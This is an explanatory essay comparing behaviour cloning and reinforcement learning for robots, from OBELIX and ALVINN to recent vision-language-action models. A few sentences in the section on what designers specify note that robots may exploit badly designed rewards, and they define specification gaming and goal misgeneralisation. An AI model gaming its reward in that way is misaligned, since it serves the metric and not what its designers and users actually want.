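# Training robots by example: what the expert must know, what the examples cost, and what follows for safe behaviour

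## What supervised learning asks of a robot's designer

Supervised learning trains a machine on examples that each pair an input with the correct output. Engineers use it to read handwriting, transcribe speech and recognise objects in photographs, as well as to train robots. For a robot, the input is a situation, meaning whatever its sensors report at one moment, and the output is an action, such as a turn of the wheels or a movement of the gripper. An expert (a person or an existing control program) supplies the correct action, called the label, for each recorded situation. Training produces a policy, a rule (nowadays usually a neural network) that gives an action for any situation the robot senses, including those nobody labelled.

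Robot builders often get their labels by recording an expert at work. Such a recording is called a demonstration, and supervised learning from demonstrations is called behaviour cloning. The university textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in four steps: collect the demonstrations, choose the form of the policy, choose a loss, and adjust the policy to make the loss over the demonstrations as small as possible.

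The loss is a number that measures how far the policy's action falls from the label. Where the robot picks from a short list of actions, the usual loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Where the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared difference, so a policy that steers 7 degrees when the label is 10 degrees incurs a loss of 9. Write s₁ to s_N for the labelled situations, a₁ to a_N for their labels, π for the policy and L for the loss. Training then looks for the π with the smallest average loss:

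(1/N) × Σ L(aᵢ, π(sᵢ))

This average stands in for something the designer cares about more and cannot compute, which is the loss to expect when the robot is at work:

Σ D(s) × L(a(s), π(s))

Here the sum runs over all situations, a(s) is the correct action in situation s, and D(s) is the probability that s occurs. In their 2004 chapter *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, the computer scientists Barto and Dietterich point out that, because of the weighting by D, common situations matter more to the result than rare ones, and situations with zero probability do not matter at all. If a policy goes wrong only in a situation that arises once in ten thousand decisions, its expected loss on the 0-or-1 scale is 0.0001, whether the mistake scuffs a skirting board or breaks someone's wrist.

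The average over the examples is a fair guide only if the examples come from the same distribution D as the situations the robot will meet. If they don't, or if there are too few of them, a policy can match every label and still act badly in new situations. Barto and Dietterich call this overfitting. The usual defence is to add a penalty for complexity, so that training selects a simple policy with a few errors over an elaborate one with none.

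Reinforcement learning does not use labels. The robot acts, receives a reward (a number that scores how well it did), and changes its policy by trial and error to obtain more reward. Barto and Dietterich compare this to a person looking for mobile phone reception. The signal indicator shows the strength where the person is standing, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk, so the person has to wander about and remember the good places. In a supervised version of the task, someone would give the person a list of places with the best spot in each marked.

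### Programs, examples and scores

Barto and Dietterich sort tasks by what people can supply. Where people can state precisely what a machine should do, a programmer can write the program and the machine does not need to learn. People can easily do many other tasks, such as reading a printed letter or steering a car, without being able to explain how. A driver who could never write down the function from the view through the windscreen to the angle of the wheel can still produce thousands of correct pairs by driving, and supervised learning needs such pairs. Barto and Dietterich also mention tasks, such as master-level chess and running a national power grid, that few or no people can perform well, although people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. For these, people can provide scores but not examples, so reinforcement learning is the natural choice.

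A label carries more information than a score. An engineer who has the label can score any action by checking whether it matches, but one who has only the score of one action can't tell whether another would have done better until the robot tries it. This is why, according to Barto and Dietterich, an engineer can always turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement learning problem by treating a low loss as a high reward, though this only makes the problem harder, and why no general method does the reverse.

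Gammelli and colleagues still divide the subject into the same three routes. They describe writing out an action for every state as very manual and sometimes intractable, warn that a robot may exploit a badly designed reward, and turn to demonstration for tasks that are easier or safer to show than to express in code or formulas.

However, a person who can do a task cannot always supply the labels a robot needs to learn it. Most people can fold a towel, but the robot needs labels for its own arms and sensors. *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (Lin, 1993), an early doctoral thesis, points out that people and robots sense different things, so the best action from a person's point of view may not be the best for a robot that lacks the information the person relied on. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, adds that designers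 often want machines to do work that is too fast, too large in scale or too dangerous for people, so no human demonstration is available.

### Knowledge and coverage

Advocates of reinforcement learning have long objected that supervised learning requires correct examples representing every situation a robot will have to deal with. For most interactive tasks, they argue, collecting such a set is impractical. The difficulty is greatest in unfamiliar territory, where learning would be most useful.

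Supervised learning requires two things, and a designer can have one without the other. Someone must know the right action, and the labelled situations must include the ones that matter in use. A lorry driver with thirty years' experience who records only dry summer days knows the right actions, but the recordings do not cover ice, and recording in winter would help. The designer of a walking robot who has a good simulator faces the opposite problem. The simulator can produce any number of stumbles, but nobody can say how much force each joint should apply a tenth of a second into one, so simulating more of them would not supply the labels.

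Lin's thesis lists three drawbacks of supervised learning. Two concern coverage, because the teacher must create many examples to cover most of what the robot will encounter and must be available to supply an answer whenever something new turns up. The third, which Lin thought researchers often neglected, concerns knowledge, because a teacher who is not an expert will not generally produce an expert robot. Lin still used teaching in his own method, which replayed a teacher's recorded lessons alongside the robot's experience and used rewards to find out how good the teacher's actions were.

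The seriousness of the complaint about coverage depends on what it takes for examples to "represent" the situations a robot will face. Supervised learning is hopeless for all but the smallest robots if every situation needs its own label, but it is much less demanding if a well-chosen sample is enough.

### Labelling a small robot by hand

The robot OBELIX, which Mahadevan and Connell of IBM described in 1991, had few enough sensors that we can easily count the situations it could face. It was a round vehicle, a foot across, that pushed cardboard boxes around a laboratory. Each of its eight sonar units gave two yes-or-no readings, one for an object between 9 and 18 inches away and one for an object between 18 and 30 inches away. An infra-red detector switched on a reading called BUMP when something was right against the front of the robot, and another reading, STUCK, came on when the drive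 motor drew too much current. These 18 binary readings give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible situations. In each of them the robot could take one of five actions: drive forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees.

Mahadevan and Connell trained OBELIX with rewards. Labelling every situation instead, at five seconds a label, would have taken an expert 1,310,720 seconds, or about 364 hours (nine working weeks).

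Nine weeks of this would be dull but feasible. However, every additional binary sensor doubles the work, and ten more would bring it to about 43 years without a break. Labelling every possible image from a camera would be infeasible. In Barto and Dietterich's example of character recognition, the input has 256 bits, which allows roughly 10⁷⁷ different images. Yet character recognition is one of the tasks that supervised learning suits best, so the method cannot depend on a label for every input.

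Supervised learning depends on generalisation, which means applying what is learned from labelled situations to similar ones. Mahadevan and Connell used a crude form of this when they merged some neighbouring sonar readings. A merged reading came on if any of the originals did, which cut the 18 bits to 9. Nine bits allow only 512 situations, which the imaginary expert could label in 43 minutes. Mahadevan and Connell also measured how similar situations were, counting a difference in a near sonar reading as 2, in a far one as 1, and in BUMP or STUCK as 5. Two situations were distinct only if the differences totalled more than 2. They used this rule to spread the effect of rewards to similar situations, but it could spread labels in the same way.

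The saving depends on a judgement about which differences matter. The heavy weights on BUMP and STUCK prevent anything learned while the robot is free from carrying over to situations where it is wedged against a wall, which seems right. Merging sonar readings is riskier because it discards information about which of the neighbouring sensors responded. If the robot should turn towards one of them and not the other, no single label for the merged situation is correct.

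Learning theory describes the same trade-off in general terms. Barto and Dietterich report a theorem that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension (for Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of the set of rules the designer allows. Roughly, this is the largest number of inputs for which those rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Take a simplified OBELIX that only chooses between driving forward and turning. The VC dimension is 262,144 if the designer allows any table, with a free choice in each situation. It is 19 if the designer allows only rules that multiply each of the 18 readings by a weight, add up the results and turn when the total passes a threshold. Weighted sums therefore need far fewer labels, but they cannot express most of the policies that a table can, possibly including the right one.

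Generalisation removes most of the labelling, but the designer must still choose which situations to label. Drawing patterns at random from the 262,144 would waste much of the expert's time, because many of them require obstacles arranged around the robot in ways that few rooms provide. Labelling only what comes up while the expert drives would miss situations that the robot will meet, because its own actions affect what it senses next, and a robot that drives slightly worse than the expert will end up in corners the expert never entered. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

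Generalisation does not reduce what the expert must know. Mahadevan and Connell admit that boxes are hard to detect with sonar, and a carton and a wall can produce the same 18 sensor bits. An expert watching the room would label the carton "forward" and the wall "turn". The policy with the least average error takes whichever action was right more often for those bits. It is wrong in the other case, even though the expert labelled both correctly, because the robot could not sense whether it faced a carton or a wall.

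### What the designer wants, supplies and gets

A designer can specify what a learning system should do through a program, a set of labelled examples or a reward. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to be in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer supplies. It is cruder, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and deducts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot then does, which may match neither of the other two.

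*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls the same levels wishes, blueprint and behaviour. It calls a gap between wishes and blueprint outer misalignment, or specification gaming, and a gap between blueprint and behaviour inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralisation, in which the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

In supervised learning, labelled examples replace the formula. Wrong labels create a gap between wishes and blueprint, which is a failure of knowledge. Failures of coverage are harder to classify. Every label may be correct while the policy goes wrong in situations the examples didn't cover, which looks like a gap between blueprint and behaviour. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which takes its terms from earlier work by Ortega and Maini, defines the blueprint more broadly, to include the training environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward.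 By that definition, choosing too narrow a set of situations is a mistake in the blueprint. The difference is partly verbal, but it affects where an engineer looks for the fault when the mug ends up on the floor even though every label is correct.

Researchers have responded to the demands for knowledge and coverage in three ways. Those who favour teaching by demonstration accept both demands and think that skilled people, good recordings and generalisation can meet them at an acceptable cost. Those who favour learning from scores prefer to let the robot discover the right action without an expert, which takes many trials and a reward that the robot can't earn by cheating. A third group treats examples as evidence about a goal and uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an expert's behaviour the reward that the expert seems to pursue. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues,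 a robot that has watched an expert drive across a city learns to prefer fast roads with few stop signs, whereas a behaviour-cloned policy would learn to turn right at a particular junction. The three groups disagree about who should correct the mistakes a robot makes once it acts for itself, how many examples a skill takes and what they cost, whether examples can settle what the designer meant, and what else a safe robot needs.

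## The case for teaching by demonstration

People already do most of the work they want robots to do. Millions fold laundry, pack orders, sort parts and load dishwashers, and do it well. Advocates of teaching by demonstration accept that someone must know the right action, but argue that for most useful jobs someone does, and can show it without being able to explain it.

When a robot learns from demonstrations, its designer also doesn't have to define success. To reward a robot for folding a T-shirt, someone must first turn "folded" into a formula that a computer can evaluate from camera images, with some allowance for creases and crooked sleeves. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt as an example of something that may be hard to convey even in ordinary language. An operator can instead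 show the robot that look by folding shirts repeatedly.

Trial and error is also risky, and slow at the start. A robot that learns from rewards alone has to tip over kettles before it learns to keep them upright. Suppose a task takes ten decisions, each with five possible actions, only one of which is right. A robot that chooses at random will finish the task on average once in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 attempts. If the only reward is for finishing, it has nothing to learn from until then, whereas a single demonstration shows it the right action for all ten decisions.

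Finally, the same training recipe works for many tasks. A team that has taught a robot to fold shirts can teach it to make coffee by recording people making coffee, without writing a new program or a new reward function. Physical Intelligence quotes a firm that packs orders using models trained this way, which praises a method that "improves in performance with data scale rather than engineering hours".

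### The broom, the van and the aeroplane

The method is more than sixty years old. In 1964 Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith trained a machine to balance a broom upright on a motorised cart. The machine used an Adaline, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its inputs were coded measurements of the cart and the broom, and its output was a push either left or right. It learned when to push each way from labels provided by a teacher who could already balance the broom.

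Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to driving. His network ALVINN, described in 1989, received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder. It had 29 units in its middle layer and 45 output units for steering, which ranged from a sharp left to a sharp right. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct steering direction. It drove a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. By 1991 a later version was learning from a person at the wheel. Its training also included artificially shifted images to teach it to recover from mistakes. After about five minutes of human driving, it could drive on several kinds of road at up to 20 miles per hour.

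In "Learning to Fly" (1992), Claude Sammut and colleagues recorded three people who each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator, from take-off to landing. The recordings held about 90,000 control actions, each stored with the state of the aircraft. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and used the recordings to build a separate decision tree for each of four controls in each stage. A decision tree chooses an action through yes-or-no tests on quantities such as altitude and pitch. Together, the trees formed an autopilot that could fly the whole route.

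In that experiment, Sammut and colleagues built separate trees for each pilot, because pilots fly the same route in different ways and a mixture of their habits may not work. They also found that an autopilot could fly more smoothly than the pilot it had learned from. A pilot's small slips and corrections were scattered, so the trees tended to leave them out and keep the regular behaviour.

### Behaviour cloning in 2026

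Today, an engineer who wants a robot to load a dishwasher starts with teleoperation. An operator moves a set of controls, often a pair of lightweight arms, and the robot's arms follow. As Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot*, the main benefit is that the recordings closely match what the robot can physically do, because the robot itself made the movements.

While the operator works, a computer stores the images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and the commands sent to its motors. People then add text descriptions. In the data for π0.7, each recording has a description of the whole task, such as "clean the kitchen", and its segments have descriptions of the individual steps, such as "open the fridge door".

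Training turns every moment of every recording into a labelled example. The input consists of recent camera images, the joint positions and the text, and the label is the run of actions that the operator performed next. Engineers call this run an action chunk. Ai and colleagues write the goal of training as finding the policy π that makes the following average as large as possible:

average of log π(a | o, C)

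Here o is the recent observations, C is the text and any other context, a is the chunk the operator performed, and π(a | o, C) is the probability the policy assigns to that chunk. The formula is the average loss of ordinary supervised learning, with −log π as the loss for each example. That loss is 0.69 if the policy assigns the operator's chunk a probability of one half, and 4.61 if it assigns one in a hundred.

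Predicting probabilities solves a problem with the squared difference, which can be lowest on average for an action that no operator took. Suppose a cup stands in the way, and half the operators steer the gripper 30 degrees to the left of it and half 30 degrees to the right. A policy that always goes left is exactly right half the time and 60 degrees out the other half, so its average squared loss is 1,800. A policy that goes straight ahead knocks over the cup every time, but its loss is only 900 because it is always 30 degrees out.

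Many current robot policies avoid this with a technique called flow matching. During training, engineers mix random noise into the recorded actions, and the network learns which way to change the mixture to bring it closer to the original actions. In use, the network starts from pure noise and makes several such changes to produce a usable chunk of actions. Depending on the starting noise, the robot can pass to the left or right of the cup, but it seldom hits it.

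Engineers usually do this training on recordings of many tasks, and often of many robots. They can then fine-tune the policy by continuing the same training, with the same inputs and outputs, on a smaller set of demonstrations of one job or one robot. The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, a podcast with two Google DeepMind researchers, reports that as few as 100 demonstrations were enough in some cases for their 2025 model.

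Once the robot is at work, it has no labels. The policy receives live camera images, joint positions and an instruction, and outputs a chunk of actions. The robot often performs only the first part of the chunk before the policy receives new inputs and predicts another. The 2025 version of Gemini Robotics sent 50 motor commands a second, and at that rate a chunk of 50 actions covers one second of movement. People may still stand by to intervene. The order-packing firm quoted by Physical Intelligence employs a remote team to do this, and lists less fatigue for that team as one of the benefits of a better model.

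### Vision-language-action models

π0.7 and Gemini Robotics are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take in images and text and produce robot actions. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a VLA small enough to run on the robot itself, lists its inputs as text, images and numbers for the state of the robot's body, and its outputs as robot actions in the form of numbers.

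Engineers typically build a VLA by taking a network already trained on text and images and training it further on robot recordings. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used such networks in robotics between about 2018 and 2021 to recognise objects or interpret requests, while a hand-engineered controller still determined how the robot moved. Policies that turn images and words into movements followed in 2022 and 2023.

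π0.7 shows how the parts fit together. Its larger part, with 4 billion adjustable numbers, started as Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. A smaller network of 860 million, which Ai and colleagues call the action expert, reads the internal signals of the large one and produces the chunk by flow matching. Errors made by the action expert during training change only the action expert. The large network learns about movement separately, by predicting actions in a coded form much as a language model predicts the next word, which makes for steadier training.

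Pretraining of this kind helps with coverage. An operator who demonstrates "throw away the silver spoon" need not repeat the task with every other kind of spoon or wording, because the network has already learned what spoons look like and that people phrase the same request in different ways. Pretraining helps much less with knowledge of how to move. Captions and web pages don't record the joint angles that lift a spoon off a wet worktop, so the robot must still learn those from demonstrations or its own attempts.

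### What the makers report

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single model performs a wide range of dexterous tasks as well as models fine-tuned for one task each. The company had trained those specialists with reinforcement learning, and according to the news site The Decoder, the single model matched them at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. In the most striking test, the model folded T-shirts on a pair of industrial arms with an 80% success rate. Nobody had recorded any folding on that robot, and the model had learned to fold from recordings of other machines.

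People can also teach π0.7 by talking. Ai and colleagues describe a person who coaches the robot through a new job, putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, one spoken instruction at a time. The coach demonstrates which step comes next without touching the controls, because the policy already has the skills to make the movements. The instructions then serve as labels for a second policy, which learns to look at the scene and give the next instruction itself, so that the robot can later do the job unaided.

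However, π0.7 did not learn only from human demonstrations. Its training data also include failed attempts and recordings of earlier robots, some of which ran policies improved by reinforcement learning. Supervised learning therefore copied some behaviour that other policies had discovered through rewards. Advocates of demonstration can accept this, since the expert can be a program as well as a person, but the result does not show that human demonstrations alone are enough.

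The company Generalist published the highest success rates in April 2026, for its model GEN-1. It first trained the model on recordings from devices people wore during everyday activities, then adapted it to each task with about one hour of robot data. The same comparison includes the company's previous model, GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 trained only on the robot data, without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
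|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The left-hand column shows the poor results of training on about an hour of robot data alone. Most of the improvement in the next column comes from the recordings of people, although no robot appears in them. This is good evidence for a broad version of the view, in which a person can demonstrate with bare hands and a small amount of robot data is enough to adapt the demonstrations to the robot. GEN-1's further gains are harder to attribute, because Generalist also used more data, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. The company adds that not every task it has attempted reaches 99%. Even 99% is not always enough, because at GEN-1's speed of 12.1 seconds per box, a robot that folded boxes continuously would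 spoil about three an hour.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) compared two models on a humanoid robot, both trained on the same teleoperated demonstrations of household and industrial tasks. A pretrained vision-language-action model, fine-tuned on the demonstrations, succeeded in 76.8% of attempts on average. A standard imitation network without the pretraining succeeded in 46.4%.

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the release of Google DeepMind's newest VLA on 10 November 2026. The tests covered more than 200 tasks, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid among them. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting points, because a 100% increase could be a rise from 45%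 to 90% or from 5% to 10%.

The same model also worked in car factories. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes trials on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers. A separate reasoning model tracked the overall task, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but as 凤凰网科技 notes, Google did not disclose the number of trials. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could easily be as low as 80%, while with 960 in 1,000 it would almost certainly be above 94%.

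Google has been less open about what part demonstrations played in these results, though it gave more detail in July about the previous generation. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, states that engineers can adapt the on-device model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The model card from Google DeepMind reports that as engineers supplied more hours of data per task, success rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on one new robot and from 6.7% to 53.3% on another. Robots clearly still learn a great deal from demonstrations, but a robot trained on a few hours of them can still fail nearly half the time.

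### Whether showing replaces specifying

Teaching by demonstration rests on the premise that a person who can do a task can teach it without specifying anything. The first difficulty is physical, because an operator has to do the task with the robot's grippers and joints, often without feeling the object in them. Potter calls this process clunky and understands that only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training. Generalist blames control delays, poor visibility and the missing sense of touch for movements that are slower and less fluid than a person's own.

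The shirt-folding result for π0.7 illustrates how much skill it takes to demonstrate a task by operating a robot. Ai and colleagues report that the policy did as well on unfamiliar arms as expert operators did on their first attempts with them. The operators presumably all knew how to fold a T-shirt, but they lacked practice at folding one with those arms.

An operator in the room can also act on things the robot cannot sense, as OBELIX's imaginary expert did with cartons and walls. Restricting operators to the robot's own camera images removes this advantage but makes an already awkward job harder.

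The policy also learns operator behaviour that nobody meant to teach. *具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻, 2026) reports a case that Huang Yongtao, chief data scientist of a robotics company in the Ant group, described at a Shanghai salon on the costs of robot data in November 2026. His team wanted a robot to pick up parcels, a fairly simple task. Its operators moved in different ways, and some were slow and hesitant. The trained robot hesitated too, and would stop with its arm halfway to the parcel.

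This was a success by the standard of the training loss. If an operator pauses for one second in mid-reach while the computer records 50 actions a second, the recording contains 50 moments with the arm still in that position. In 49 of them the next action is to stay still, and in one it is to move on. A policy that always chose the most common action would never move again, and one that followed the proportions would wait a second on average, as the operator did. Longer action chunks reduce the problem because a chunk can extend past the end of the pause. Averaging smoothed out the pilots' slips in the flight simulator, but it does not help here because hesitation is the regular behaviour in those moments.

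Huang's team solved the problem by having its fastest operator record several hundred new demonstrations, after which the training converged on a usable policy. The new recordings were faster, but they also came from one person, and the consistency may have helped as much as the speed. Whichever mattered more, the team needed only better demonstrations, not a reward or a program, which is an advantage of teaching by demonstration.

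Yet the team had to decide that the fastest operator was the one to copy. That is probably right for cardboard parcels. With parcels of glassware, the hesitant operators might have been the careful ones, and the recordings don't show whether a pause was caution or indecision. Selecting demonstrations is therefore a way of specifying what the robot should do, even if nobody writes the specification down.

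In π0.7 the judgement is explicit. Ai and colleagues keep poor recordings and annotate each attempt with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and marks on the segments where the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp an object. The policy receives these annotations as input during training, so it learns what both slow, clumsy attempts and quick, clean ones look like. In use, the engineers can ask for the quick, clean kind. The training is still supervised learning with recorded actions as the labels, but a person who scores an attempt four out of five is doing something very close to assigning a reward.

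## The case for learning from scores

Scoring a robot's attempt to fold a shirt is usually easier than folding the shirt well with the robot's arms. For some tasks, people can only supply a score. When a robot stumbles, for example, they can see whether it fell but can't label the movements it should have made. Advocates of reinforcement learning conclude that designers should not depend on an expert's answers. They argue that even where experts exist, a robot that only copies them cannot discover that another method works better.

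### The limits of human answers

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the current version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the work on the game of Go at the AI company DeepMind, and Sutton and Barto wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can make a machine competent at many human tasks, but doubt that it can go much further, because records of what people have already done don't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries.

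A machine that imitates people also inherits their mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that a machine trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of gods, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton propose that machines should do the same.

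The objection applies to some scores as well as to labels. An expert who reads a cake recipe and marks it out of ten can reward only ideas they already appreciate, and a reward learned from such judgments has the same limit. But someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, which measures the consequences of an action. For a robot, grounded rewards would include how long it took to do a job, how much energy it used and how many parts it dropped.

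Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a program that writes proofs in a formal language. Its training began with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system, and it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

An imitator can do better than its expert in some respects. The autopilots that Sammut and colleagues built flew more smoothly than the pilots they copied, but they still flew the pilots' route in the pilots' way. To find a better route, they would have needed some measure of how good a route was.

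### Players that passed their teachers

The clearest evidence that a learner can surpass the experts it learns from comes from Go. DeepMind first used supervised learning to train AlphaGo's network to predict the moves of strong human players from records of their games. The program then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

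AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned without human games. It started from the rules and random moves, and after three days of playing itself it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind trained another network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day. Silver and Sutton add that AlphaZero, a successor, discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play both games.

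But Go suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The rules determine who has won, a computer can set up a new board instantly, and nothing breaks. Silver and Sutton concede that the methods of that period did not carry over from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They think agents that can act in the world and get rewards from it will now extend reinforcement learning to those problems.

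For robots, the time each attempt takes is part of that gap. If a robot needed as many attempts as AlphaProof generated proofs, and each took 30 seconds, it would need 95 years. A thousand robots could finish in five weeks, but someone would have to look after them all. Silver and Sutton count the slowness of physical trials as a safety benefit because it may limit how fast AI can improve itself, but it is a drawback for a company that needs a trained robot soon.

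### How OBELIX learned to push boxes

A robot can learn a task in far fewer attempts if its designers divide the task into parts. Mahadevan and Connell did this in 1991 with OBELIX, the small round robot with 18 yes-or-no sensor readings and five possible actions. They split box pushing into three behaviours, each with its own rewards, and let the robot learn each one separately.

| Behaviour, highest priority first | When it applies | Points gained | Points lost |
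|---|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | While the robot is stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards | 1 for moving forward again | 3 for staying stalled |
| Pushing | While the robot is pushing a box, and for 5 steps afterwards | 1 for each step forward in contact | 3 for losing contact |
| Finding | Always | 3 for driving forward and getting a near reading from the front sonar | 1 if there is no such reading |

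OBELIX learned by a method known as Q-learning. The method keeps an estimate, Q(x, a), of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in situation x. After each action, the computer corrects the estimate:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β × (r + γ × E(y) − Q(x, a))

Here r is the reward the action earned, y is the situation it led to, and E(y) is the highest estimate for any action in y. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error each update corrects.

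Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. OBELIX drives forward, comes close to something and earns 3 points, so the estimate for driving forward in that situation rises to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Later, the robot turns left and ends up in the same situation. The turn earns nothing, but it leads to a situation worth 1.5, so the estimate for the turn rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.675. Credit for finding an object thus spreads back to the actions that led to it, although nobody labelled any of them as correct.

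The robot took the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise, to keep trying alternatives. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, too few to try all five actions in each of the 512 situations that remained after merging sonar readings, a total of 2,560 combinations. Mahadevan and Connell therefore applied each correction to similar situations too, judging similarity by their weighted count of differing readings. In a second version, the computer grouped situations into clusters, each with a single estimate.

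They compared the results with those of a program they wrote by hand and a robot that acted at random. At finding boxes, both versions of the learner improved steadily and did much better than the random robot, but not as well as the hand-written program. The version with clusters ended with an average of 0.16 points a step, which is 29% of the way from the worst possible score, −1, to the best, 3. No robot could come close to 3, because it would have to be approaching something at every step.

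On all three behaviours, the learners came close to the hand-written program or beat it. The random robot did badly at finding and pushing but well at getting unstuck, because moving randomly beside a wall soon frees a robot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewards can save programming work, but it gives little evidence about whether learners can surpass an expert, since the program they were compared with was written by two engineers for a robot with poor sensors.

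Mahadevan and Connell also tested a single learner that handled the whole task. It earned 1 point for each step of pushing a box and nothing otherwise. With clusters, it pushed a box for 35 of the 2,000 steps, compared with 72 for the three separate behaviours. With the similarity measure, the figures were 27 and 65.

The researchers argue that separate behaviours earn rewards more often, so credit for each reward has to be passed back through fewer actions. This is plausible, but the divided robot also had penalties and ready-made rules for switching between behaviours, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Even 72 steps is less than 4% of the run, which the researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes with sonar.

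The designers never specified which way OBELIX should turn, but they did decide when each behaviour applied and which one took priority. They saw that if pushing ended the moment the robot lost touch with a box, it could never learn to recover, so they kept the behaviour active for five more steps. They also rewarded the robot for approaching anything its front sonar detected, including walls. Making these decisions took much less work than labelling 262,144 situations, but it required people who understood how to push a box with a round robot.

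### Showing first and scoring afterwards

Mahadevan and Connell suggested that their approach might extend to harder tasks if the robot could watch a person do them. Lin was already combining a teacher's lessons with rewards. In 2000, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed that designers should first show a robot what to do and then reward it. AlphaGo and AlphaProof later followed this order.

Training a robot on demonstrations before it practises for a score removes most of the wait for a first success. A robot that chooses at random almost never gets ten decisions in a row right. If demonstrations teach it to choose correctly 80% of the time, it gets all ten right in 0.8¹⁰ of its attempts, or about one in nine, and has successes to learn from within minutes. It also does less damage during practice, because a robot that already keeps the kettle upright most of the time will spill less water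 while learning to pour faster.

Physical Intelligence applied the idea to a vision-language-action model, π*0.6, in November 2025. The company first trained the model on demonstrations, then had it practise on real tasks while people marked each episode as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The company used these records to train a second network to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. It labelled an action good if the action brought the robot closer to finishing than expected. It then trained the policy on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input, so that engineers could set that input to "good" when the robot was at work.

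The company reported that on some of its hardest tasks this more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In longer trials, the model made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. This is strong evidence that practice can improve a robot well beyond what it learned from demonstrations. It is less certain how much the scores contributed, because the human corrections were themselves a kind of new demonstration. The gains are also relative to an earlier policy, not to a person folding laundry by hand.

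Supervised learning can pass such gains on to other robots. The company's later model, π0.7, learned partly from recordings of robots that had improved through rewards.

### The people behind autonomous practice

A robot that practises needs a reset after each attempt, which returns the scene to its starting state (by putting a cup back, for example), and a success detector, which determines whether the attempt worked. Its surroundings must also stay much the same. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) investigated how much human work this takes. They trained policies on demonstrations, let the robot practise autonomously with them, added the successful attempts to the training data, and trained again.

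The researchers, at Stanford University, were interested in useful jobs such as folding laundry, but repeatedly had to choose easier tasks. Laundry varied too much, so they tried folding a single sock. A policy trained on 250 demonstrations succeeded about 30% of the time, but success was hard to detect automatically. A detector trained on 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-checked attempts was still wrong in 10% to 20% of cases. The researchers switched to a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, but still got results that software could not classify.

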